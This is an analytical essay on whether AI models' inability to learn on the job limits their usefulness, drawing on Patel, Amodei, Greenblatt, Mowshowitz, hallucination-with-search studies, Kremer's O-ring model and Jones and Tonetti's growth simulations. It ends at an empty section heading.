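In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that it is impractical for AI companies to train every useful skill into a model before releasing it, because he thinks most jobs require some skills that are specific to one company and change from day to day. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that a company could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and it would not be worth building a separate training process for this laboratory's macrophages and then another for its next small task. A human worker learns such things from a few comments.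 Patel accepts that it makes sense to train common skills, such as using a web browser, into a model once.

In June 2025, Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on Patel's podcast that even without further progress, companies could automate white-collar tasks within about five years by collecting data on each one. Patel also expected many tasks to be automated this way. But he still hired a person to rewrite his transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could do it, because the person would learn his preferences. He did not derive the 25% figure from data on jobs.

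Patel also rejects the idea that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology, which he calls "cope". He argues that skilled immigrants start work quickly in unfamiliar companies, and that an AI with the same abilities would be even easier to take on because it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes. He adds that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what he would expect if models could do the same work. The shortfall may well mean that models lack something, but it doesn't establish that they lack continual learning rather than reliability or skill with computers.

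His own forecasts suggest that learning is not the limit everywhere. In June 2025, he gave even odds that an AI could do his company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that AI would learn on the job as a human does by 2032. The taxes would take a good manager a week and include chasing missing invoices by email. If both dates were right, an AI would handle a long, messy office project four years before it could learn like an employee. He doubted the tax forecast mostly because of computer use, for which developers had little training data. In December, he predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning but still not have automated all knowledge work, because other abilities would turn out to be missing.

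### From AGI to usefulness

Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage a bottleneck on the path to AGI, then shift to usefulness, writing that "amnesia" limits the utility of AI systems by forcing them to relearn the context in every interaction. They similarly write that poor visual reasoning limits what agents can do in complex digital environments. Both claims about usefulness are plausible, but supporting them would require evidence from actual work, not only test scores.

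Patel argues in the opposite direction and has some evidence from work, though much of it is his own experience with the models of 2025. In December, he defined AGI as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. By that definition, anything that stops a model from replacing enough employees also stops it from being AGI. He called current models "magical" and expected them to take over many tasks, but denied that they could work as employees.

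The two arguments also concern somewhat different abilities. Many of Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests measure recall, such as remembering an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of yesterday's draft novel, while Patel wants continual learning. One memory test comes close to that by checking whether a system keeps applying a user's corrections without a reminder.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

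### Patel's change of forecast

By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about how much this bottleneck would slow AI down. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

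He has reversed his view of the argument that companies would first automate AI research and then let the automated researchers solve continual learning. In December 2025, he called it "super implausible" that systems without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. He changed his mind after AI systems went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. They did this, he notes, without the ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. He thinks AI research suits them even better, since a company can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient and needs less new theory.

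Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up the research. METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI use probably accounted for most of the speedup. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

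Patel has kept his claim about jobs. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated that the learning abilities models lack "do in fact impair their productivity". GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but it "can't be my video editor". He now believes that this weakness limits work like editing much more than it limits AI research, and that automated research will remove it. This is a large concession for the weakest-link inference, because the same missing ability can then block one kind of work while another advances very quickly.

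The August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website contains no comparable change of view, but their 2025 paper already allowed for something like Patel's new forecast. They define "Recursive AI" as an AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human help, and they write that strategically important kinds of AI such as this one could arrive before AGI. A system with no long-term memory storage could therefore automate AI research without contradicting their definition of AGI, if the research doesn't require that ability. METR's finding for well-scoped tasks leaves open whether longer projects require it, because in those projects researchers have to build on months of their own failed experiments.

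## The case that other abilities and tools compensate

Many people who work with AI systems accept that the models can't store new memories and still reject the weakest-link inference. They care whether the system gets the work done, by whatever means it has. Most of them dispute the premise that nothing else can do what the missing ability normally does. Some also think other weaknesses stop the models sooner.

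### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued on Patel's podcast in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that broad training combined with learning from the context window may be enough without continual learning.

Amodei's precedent for broad training is OpenAI's early language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and the model did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the internet and picked up skills that nobody had set out to teach it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data, though not very well. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Practice on enough different tasks would produce a general skill, so developers would not need to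 train a model on every company's procedures. If he is right, a model might learn to recognise the macrophages in Patel's example from a few labelled slides.

Amodei describes learning within the context window as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He points out that a million tokens is a lot of text, and that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 67 hours, or a little over eight working days, which is far less than the six months Patel allows a new video editor. But Patel later estimates that a million tokens hold only about an hour of video, so a model could take in a firm's written procedures much more easily than an editor's footage.

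Amodei said the existing methods "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he was more confident that they could generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, but he thought they could get most of the way to these outcomes without it.

Patel asked when an AI could do the job as well as an editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei imagined a system that would look through Patel's old interviews and their edit history, read what people wrote about them online, and question Patel and his staff. Research at the start of the job would replace months of experience. The system would have to operate a computer reliably, which Amodei said was one of the things blocking deployment. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen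 from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

Amodei agreed that something was holding the models back but disagreed about what. Patel replied that better computer use wouldn't be enough, because models didn't improve with his feedback even on text-only tasks.

### Whether programming is a special case

Amodei's main evidence came from programming. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, and that unfamiliarity with a codebase was "not high up on the list of complaints" he saw about Claude Code. If the inability to learn on the job were the binding constraint, programmers would probably complain about it constantly.

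This is informal evidence from the head of the company that sells the product, and he cited no survey. Users' impressions can also be wrong. Patel mentioned a study of experienced developers working on code they already knew. They believed AI tools had made them faster, but they had become about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and he put the overall speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. METR later concluded that AI probably explained most of a much larger speedup at Anthropic, which suggests he was right at least about the direction.

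Patel's more important objection was that a codebase is an "external scaffold of memory". It preserves what earlier programmers built, and an agent can read it before starting work. He doubted that many other jobs have anything like it, and he thought this advantage explained why AI had progressed so quickly in programming.

Amodei accepted the description and drew the opposite conclusion. If reading the code gives a model everything it needs, the model can do within its context window what takes a new programmer six months. People call this learning on the job because they can't read and retain a whole codebase in one sitting, but a model can take in the same knowledge as input.

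His answer works for any job whose knowledge somebody has written down, but it doesn't show how many jobs are like that, which was Patel's point. Someone could settle the disagreement by giving a model the complete records of another kind of work, such as a law firm's files or an editor's past cuts with the client's comments, and comparing it with an experienced employee, but neither of them suggested this. Even a codebase can leave things out, such as the reason for the improvement that Claude Code undid for Patel.

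### Greenblatt and Mowshowitz on Patel's essay

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a June 2025 comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thought that for most useful tasks, models were "limited by something other than 'learning on the job'". In software engineering, for example, he said that models working alone could not yet match a person given three hours, because they were bad agents or simply confused. A person has little time to learn on the job in three hours, so failures on such short tasks probably do have other causes.

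But the argument applies to the models of mid-2025. As developers fix the other weaknesses and give models longer projects, learning could become the binding constraint. Greenblatt also conceded that learning might already be the limit for Patel's podcast tasks, and he shared Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

Greenblatt did not think the missing ability required a wholly new kind of system. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree. Developers could make up for slow learning by using more computing power and copying one model's lessons to every user. He therefore expected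 AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners, which is roughly the order Patel himself came to expect in November 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argued that even if models stopped improving, people "would build around what the models can do" instead of giving up when the models didn't fit "existing human-shaped holes". In reply to Patel's saxophone comparison, he said the teacher could hand over millions of words of notes, bring back the same student as often as she liked, and give that student new tools. He was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, which would produce the music without anyone learning the instrument.

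He also suggested simpler workarounds for Patel's problems. Patel could start each essay session with a collection of earlier drafts and corrections, and could stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement by explaining the reason for it in a code comment, as human programmers do. Mowshowitz pointed out that employers spend years training some employees, far more than the hundred hours Patel had spent on his tools.

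Mowshowitz had not tested these proposals, though. He said he didn't yet know whether the code comments worked. He thought he could solve the wider problem with a team behind him, but a firm may reasonably prefer hiring an editor to hiring a team of engineers to make up for a model's poor memory.

### Factual recall with search

One of GPT-5's low scores, its zero for avoiding hallucination, already has a workaround that researchers have tested thoroughly. To earn the four points, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of SimpleQA's questions without search or other tools, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure how accurately it recalls what it learned in training. GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30%.

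Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that the reasoning version of GPT-5 can reach 95.1% on SimpleQA when it searches the web. At most 4.9% of its answers are then wrong, just inside Hendrycks and colleagues' limit, so allowing search would be enough to raise the score on this test from zero points to four. There is little room for further improvement, since an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are faulty.

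SimpleQA uses facts that don't change. In *Look It Up* (2025, since updated with tests from August 2026), Kale asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their training ended and allowed up to two searches for each. All four became more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rose from 41.4% to 74.7%. When it chose to search, it corrected 295 answers it had got wrong without search and spoiled 33 it had got right. GPT-5 rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but this result is less reliable because Kale's breakdown lists 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, while 75.5% accuracy would leave only about 192.

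Search matters most for facts that changed after training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 such facts, including footballers' transfers, company revenues and new warnings on drug labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 23.3% of the open questions it attempted without search and 93.5% of those it attempted with search. When asked whether a given statement was accurate, Luna was right 55.7% of the time without search, not much better than chance, and 97.5% of the time with it.

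Kale's results for recently changed facts were much worse. None of the four models got more than 72% of 288 questions right. One reason is that the models could answer without searching. GPT-5 didn't search for about 8% of the questions and got all of those wrong. But even when it did search, it was right only about 77% of the time. Kale then ran a Google search for every question, had the same model summarise the top two results, and gave it the summary before it answered. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.9%. Since the model was the same, most of the shortfall came from how the system searched.

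### What search still gets wrong

Luna's remaining errors show how a model can fail to use the right evidence even when it is available. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. In more than half of its searches, Luna answered from the short extracts in the results without opening a page.

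The researchers then gave Luna and six other model set-ups the same fixed search results. Answers based only on the extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Putting the right page in the context window helped even more. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, mistook an athlete's former club for the current one in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, but in none when the researchers supplied the page. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, still made the mistake in 8 of 49 cases with the page supplied. Measurements inside Qwen3 8B suggest that the new club often ranked above the old one partway through processing, but below it by the end.

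A tool's value depends partly on the ability of the model using it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models detect and correct false statements. It found that weaker models gained more from search, but even with search they could do worse than the best models did without it.

Long answers are a much harder test than single facts. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with models about law, medicine, research papers and programming. In the first three subjects, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. In programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four subjects fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2's in thinking mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2%.

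| Test | Model | Correct or supported without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older facts (Kale) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| Older facts (Kale) | GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Recently changed facts (Kale) | GPT-5 | Not tested | 71.4% |
| Recently changed facts (Walters and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% |
| Long answers (Fan and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, thinking | 46.2% | 61.8% |
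| Long answers (Fan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 69.8% |

Search eliminated most of the invented sources. On questions about research papers, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the sources failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models often can't open PDFs, the format of most papers. Search didn't help in some subjects, such as law, where GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

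### Arithmetic by running code

For arithmetic, the usual workaround is to have the model write a short program, which a computer then runs. The program multiplies two twenty-digit numbers exactly, even if the model is unreliable at doing so unaided. Unlike a search, it can't return an out-of-date answer, but it will calculate the wrong thing if the model has misunderstood the question.

This workaround hardly affects the capability profile, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have full marks for arithmetic. The test's word problems involve small numbers, such as how many pens Janet has after buying several bags of them. A firm's accounts involve much longer calculations, so it makes sense to use a program for them even with a model that scores full marks, just as people with full marks in arithmetic use spreadsheets.

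### Length, cost and reliability

A workaround that succeeds on single questions may still fail on longer work. Suppose a system with search gets 95% of facts right and its errors are independent. A memo containing 40 such facts has about a 13% chance of being error-free.

Using a tool also involves the work of checking the answers. Kale found that search added a negligible fee of about one cent per question, but when Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims in answers about research papers, the work took them around ten hours. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. When Kale switched search on for Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 14 to 26 percentage points.

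Some jobs need a more reliable workaround than others. Someone settling an argument about who runs PayPal can tolerate an occasional mistake. The law firm in Reynolds's example, which rejects untraceable sources, could not use a system that gets 7% of its references wrong unless someone checked every reference first.

The workarounds that Amodei and Mowshowitz propose for memory have to meet the same conditions over weeks of work. A fair trial would give a system its notes, files and long context window, have it work on one project for a month, and measure its errors, its computing costs and the hours people spent keeping it on track.

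## The case that the limit lies in the workflow

Some writers accept that one weak part can hold back everything else, but they look for it in the steps of the work rather than in the model's abilities. A step may need a person's judgement, a regulator's approval or a physical object, and improving the model's abilities won't remove that need. These writers mostly dispute the last premise of the weakest-link inference, that no other shortfall limits the result first.

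### The O-ring model

The standard model of weak links in production comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because its O-rings, a type of seal, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer also notes that clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price, and that a company can fail because of bad marketing even if it designs and manufactures its product excellently.

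In the model, making a product takes n tasks. The quality of a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after a given worker has performed that task. A q of 0.95 can mean that she does it perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or that she always loses 5% of the value. Leaving out machinery and the scale of production, Kremer multiplies the qualities together:

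share of maximum value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a job has ten tasks, nine with a quality of 0.95 and one with a quality of 0.20. Multiplying these gives a result of about 0.13. Raising the nine good tasks to 0.99 increases the result only to 0.18, while raising the tenth to 0.95 increases it to 0.60. Even if the other nine were perfect, the result could not exceed 0.20 without improving the tenth.

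This is the rule behind the geometric mean, applied to tasks instead of abilities, so a 10% improvement in any task raises the result by 10%. The tenth task matters most in the example because it has the most room to improve. If the firm could only raise it from 0.20 to 0.22, working on the other nine would help more.

The value of improving one task also depends on how well the others are done. Raising the tenth task from 0.20 to 0.95 adds 0.47 when the other nine are at 0.95, but only 0.10 when they are at 0.80. Firms with good workers therefore gain most from hiring another good one. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and why small differences in skill could produce very large differences in income between countries. He accepts that each pattern might have other causes, so they make the model plausible but don't show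 that it describes any particular job.

Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, since two mediocre chefs don't make one good one. This assumption fits AI less well than it fits people, because a firm can run an AI system many times at low cost. If a system succeeds at a task 20% of the time, its attempts are independent, and somebody can reliably recognise a success, then ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. Repeated attempts would work for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but much less well for an edited video, where recognising the good version is a large part of the editor's skill.

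### Time freed for the remaining tasks

Each worker in Kremer's model performs one task, so the model doesn't show what happens when a machine takes over part of a job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, whose qualities are multiplied together to determine output. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, she spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

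The economist Alex Imas sets out the calculation in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is her productivity, a, multiplied by the time she spends on it. She does best by dividing her time equally. If a machine then performs k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ, she divides the same hours among the remaining n − k:

output before = (a × h/n)ⁿ

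output after = θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With two tasks, each done at quality 1, output starts at 1. If a machine takes over one task and does it at quality 0.6, the worker spends twice as long on the other, which doubles that task's quality to 2 and raises output to 1.2. In this example, any machine better than 0.5 raises output, so a firm can gain from automating a task even if the machine does it worse than the worker did.

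The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. With ten tasks and a machine that does five of them at 0.8, the same formula multiplies output by more than ten, which is hard to believe in a real office. A lawyer who already reads contracts with 95% accuracy can't double her accuracy by taking twice as long. The mechanism is most convincing for tasks that people currently rush. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the examples of a manager who spends less time scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a radiologist who spends less time on routine sorting and more on combining evidence into a diagnosis.

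Gans connects this to Dario Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". On the O-ring view, the remaining 10% may become more valuable, because every improvement in it multiplies the value of a large amount of cheap, good work. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) reach a similar conclusion from a different model, in which automation displaces labour from some tasks and raises the return to skill in the others.

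Higher value per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs, however. If each worker produces ten times as much and customers buy only slightly more as the price falls, the firm needs far fewer workers. Radiology seems to have gained jobs instead. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and reports that there are now more of them, on higher pay. Jones attributes this to radiologists doing more than reading scans. Growing demand for scans could have produced the same result, so the example is consistent with the O-ring model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

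### Exposure scores

The O-ring model also casts doubt on exposure scores, a common way of predicting which jobs AI will affect by estimating how many of an occupation's tasks it could help with. In the best-known study, from 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it took. They found that about 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

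As Imas points out, the study measured where AI could be involved in a job, but many readers took it as a forecast of how much of the job would disappear. Such a forecast assumes that tasks are separable, meaning that automating one doesn't change the value of another. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, averaged exposure scores will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

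Imas thinks exposure scores can understate the risk to workers whose jobs have few tasks. A management consultant has high exposure, but she does seven or eight tasks that depend on each other, so if a machine takes over her slides and data analysis, she can concentrate on her clients. A long-haul truck driver has lower exposure, but most of his job is one task, driving, and once a machine can do it, he has little left to concentrate on.

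The employer's incentives widen the gap. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If it is the last task in a job that still needs a person, the employer saves the whole wage. If nineteen others remain, the employer still has to pay somebody to do them. Removing the last weak link in a job is therefore worth more than removing any earlier one, and a job that has changed slowly for years might disappear suddenly. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) add in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the gains depend on where the exposed steps fall in a workflow as well as on how many there are.

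### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) extends this reasoning from one job to the American economy. It combines tasks using the CES formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which is low enough for the scarcest tasks to limit output. Within a single task, though, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Automating a task means switching it from people to machines.

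The low elasticity makes even extreme improvements in a few tasks look modest. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of the American economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%, and even with an elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. The formula gives a gain of about 19%. With an elasticity of 0.75, however, the same change would more than triple GDP, so the result depends greatly on a number that nobody has measured for AI.

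Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones again finds a gain of 19% in a later article, although cognitive work is now assumed to make up half of the economy. The two results agree because the assumed share and elasticity changed in opposite directions. A share of one half gives 19% with an elasticity of 0.2, the value in a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

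Jones and Tonetti have two main reasons for choosing a low elasticity. Studies of how easily machines replace workers in general usually find values below 1, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also point to the share of business income that goes to owners of computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have used so much more of it that its share would have risen.

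### Evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti studied how much automation has contributed to growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Firms gained mainly by moving more tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, productivity in American private business would have grown 87% less by 2023.

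This supports the weak-link view quite directly, because it means better machines were of little use without progress on the tasks people still did. But Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks firms had automated, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The 87% also falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and say the numbers may change.

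### Simulated growth

Jones and Tonetti then simulated a future in which machines can also automate research. Automation produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks. They call this feedback a flywheel, and the tasks that still need people slow it down.

In the simulation's slower scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the faster scenario, the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, the equations for this scenario give infinite income by about 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means only that growth in the model keeps accelerating without limit.

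If 3% of tasks must always stay with people, growth eventually falls towards half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow version, though, this future looks the same as full automation for about 75 years, so during that time an observer couldn't tell from growth figures whether the last few weak links were permanent.

The projected dates have moved considerably between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports a delay of 75 years before explosive growth. In the faster scenario in Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The claim that weak links delay the gains has not changed, but the length of the delay is much less certain.

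Jones also argues that weak links can make harm arrive sooner than large gains, because someone who wants to cause damage needs to break only one link, while large gains require machines to take over nearly all of them. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he gives the example of a person using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system.

### Removing many weak links at once

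Jones and Tonetti assume that the set of tasks never changes. In farming, for example, "till the soil" has always been a task, but the procedure has changed from hand tools to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor. They treat a new procedure as making people or machines more productive at an old task. This keeps the model simple, but it also makes the remaining human tasks look like a list that machines gradually work through, as they have since 1950.

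The blog Bayesian Investor objected in July 2026 that AI has broken this pattern. Earlier machines each did one job, but a modern AI system applies what it learns on one task to others. Capable robots could extend this to physical work, and then many human weak links would disappear together. The blog predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's hard examples matter for growth. These examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog also predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before the latest systems could have had much effect.

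The formula for infinite automation shows why it matters whether weak links are removed one by one. At an elasticity of 0.3, removing a third of the economy's weak links raises output by 19%, removing 95% multiplies it by about 3.6, and removing 99% multiplies it by about 7. Because most of the gains come at the end, a technology that removed nearly all the links within a few years would pass quickly through the stage in which progress looks disappointing. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly finds that automating most tasks would raise output very substantially even with severe bottlenecks.

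This objection accepts the weak-link model but disputes its dates. Jones and Tonetti already include a future in which machines do everything, and Bayesian Investor expects weak links such as energy to keep limiting growth after human labour no longer does. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon robots will be able to do physical work. Bayesian Investor argues partly from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and expects them to carry over to physical tasks. That is a large step, because progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence of how soon a machine will be able to rewire a house. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the American government's 2005 robot-car race.

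Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies a different gap in Jones and Tonetti's model. A single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so researchers in the model can't choose to work on the task that is holding everything up. In reality, they have a strong financial reason to do so. Coey also suggests adding tasks that people and machines perform together, and digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment much faster than the human workforce.

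### Reverse salients

Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier" in the 2023 study of knowledge workers, has described how developers concentrate on bottlenecks. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), he borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical power systems, who used it for a part of a system that has fallen behind the rest. Hughes noticed that one such problem, technical or social, often stalled progress in a technical system.

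Mollick's example of a stalled workflow is the systematic review, in which researchers find and combine all the good studies on a medical question. A team used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its thoroughness. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and extracted data more accurately than the human reviewers. The work took two days, and the researchers estimated that it would have taken people about 12 work-years. But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet Mollick concludes that the process still needs a human expert.

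Neither gap looks like a missing mental ability. A system that can summarise a clinical trial can write a polite email, but this one had no way to send it and wait for the reply. A reader who could accept a few missing data points might not need the human, and the system was very useful either way.

Some steps would remain slow no matter how capable the model became. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, doctors still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait, and the US Food and Drug Administration still requires people to review the application. Suppose discovery takes two years of a ten-year project. Making it instantaneous would shorten the project to eight years, and any further improvement in the AI's chemistry would save no more time.

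Mollick expects sudden jumps in capability where the lagging part is technical. AI companies had tried to get their models to make slide presentations by writing code for each slide. The models could already choose and summarise the material, but the slides were dull. In late 2025, Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw legible text, and its NotebookLM application began producing each slide as a picture. Mollick could then ask for the same content in a hand-drawn or 1980s punk style. He admits that this didn't completely solve the problem, because users couldn't edit the pictures. His evidence comes from his own trials and doesn't measure anyone's work, but it shows how a small improvement in one component can let a model use abilities it already had.

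Mollick thinks AI companies deliberately work on whatever is holding their systems back, and gives mathematics as an example of an obvious weakness that they fixed quickly. Coey says the growth model leaves out this kind of directed effort. If Mollick is right, a bottleneck identified today may have been replaced by another by the time an employer has planned around it. He advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, and suggests that memory might be the next bottleneck to be solved.

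He is less confident about memory elsewhere in the same essay, where he writes that models' inability to learn new tasks permanently may be harder to fix than researchers expect, and that models without memory will struggle with many jobs. Developers' attention makes a breakthrough more likely but can't guarantee one. Developers also have little power over a reverse salient that is a law or a clinical trial.

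### Tasks and abilities

A task is a piece of work that produces a usable result, such as a formatted balance sheet. An ability belongs to whoever does the work and contributes to many tasks. The distinction is easy to miss because researchers sometimes measure the same job both ways. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes an exposure score by Felten, Raj and Seamans that links advances in AI to a list of human abilities, whereas Eloundou and colleagues' score is based on tasks.

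A task can usually be done with several different mixes of abilities. A slide deck can be made by programming or by drawing, just as a farmer can till the soil with strong arms or a tractor. So a very low score on one ability makes a task impossible only if every available way of doing it needs that ability.

A person can also take over a task from an AI system, but she can't supply an ability it lacks. For example, a researcher can email the investigators who ran a clinical trial and pass their answers to the system, and that step is then done as well as she can do it. She can't give the system her memory in the same way. She can keep notes and supply them, but that is a new task, which she has to repeat whenever the work depends on something from the past.

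Because of this difference, a mildly weak ability can reduce a job's value more than one very weak task does. In the earlier example of ten tasks, nine at 0.95 and one at 0.20, the job keeps 13% of its maximum value, and giving the weak task to a person who does it at 0.95 raises that to 60%. If poor memory instead lowers five of the ten tasks to 0.6 and the other five stay at 0.95, the job keeps only 6% of its value, and giving one of the five weaker tasks to a person raises that only to about 10%. These figures assume, as Kremer does, that mistakes are independent. If a single forgotten instruction spoils all five tasks together, the loss is smaller, but giving one of them to a person doesn't help at all.

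The workflow view is therefore strongest where a weakness affects one separable step, like the emails in the Cochrane reviews. Patel's video editor is a harder case because knowing what he likes affects which clips she chooses, where she cuts and how she writes the titles. Patel can't assign the part that needs this knowledge to a person and leave the rest of the editing to a machine.

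## What a score of zero measures

A weak ability can hold back a job like video editing only if the system doing the job lacks it. A zero on a test is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The tester may have switched off the part of the system that supplies the ability, or a pass mark may have turned a partial ability into a zero. The model may also have failed at something else, such as reading the question.

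### The rules of the memory test

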